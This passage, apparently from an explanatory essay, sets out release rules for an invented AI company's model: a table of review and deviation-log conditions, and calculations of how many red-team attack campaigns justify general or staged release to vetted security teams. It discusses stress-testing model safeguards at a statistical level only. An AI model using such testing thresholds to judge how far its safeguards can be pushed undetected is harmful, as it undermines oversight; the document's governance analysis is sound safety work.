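| Tightening condition | A real attack is better evidence than a simulated one | Investigators may never learn which model an attacker used |
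| Review date | A late review delays the company's next release but doesn't remove the protection | A company in a hurry will press for a quick, shallow review |
| Reviewer | The company can't pick someone agreeable or release the model before the findings | Few people are qualified, so the independent body may have little choice |
| Deviation log | Readers can tell a late test from a changed rule | The company writes the log, so a hidden breach will be missing until somebody else finds it |

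The relaxing condition has two steps because a limited release reduces the possible damage more than it reduces the benefits. Suppose the 200 security teams would provide a fifth of the model's yearly benefit, or $20 million. Suppose also that the worst likely damage is $1 billion, since the company knows who the teams are and can cut off their access quickly. The acceptable risk is then 2 percent a year instead of 0.1 percent. Sixty clean campaigns are evidence that the success rate is below 5 percent. If one vetted user a year turned out to be an attacker, and the target's defences failed one time in five, the yearly risk would be at most about 1 percent, below the acceptable 2 percent. The NIH also relaxed its DNA rules in stages.

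The invented company's first draft required only 300 hours of attacks before release. That is enough time for seven 40-hour campaigns, and even if none succeeded, the true success rate could still be one in three. The company now requires 300 campaigns for general release. These would take 12,000 hours and cost $2.4 million at $200 an hour, which is affordable if holding back the model costs society $100 million a year.

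The final figure of 0.1 percent still depends on an estimate of ten serious attackers a year. If there are 100, the same test results support only the claim that the yearly risk is below 1 percent, and the company must keep the line or find stronger safeguards. It should publish its estimate in the safety case, because police and security firms may have better information.
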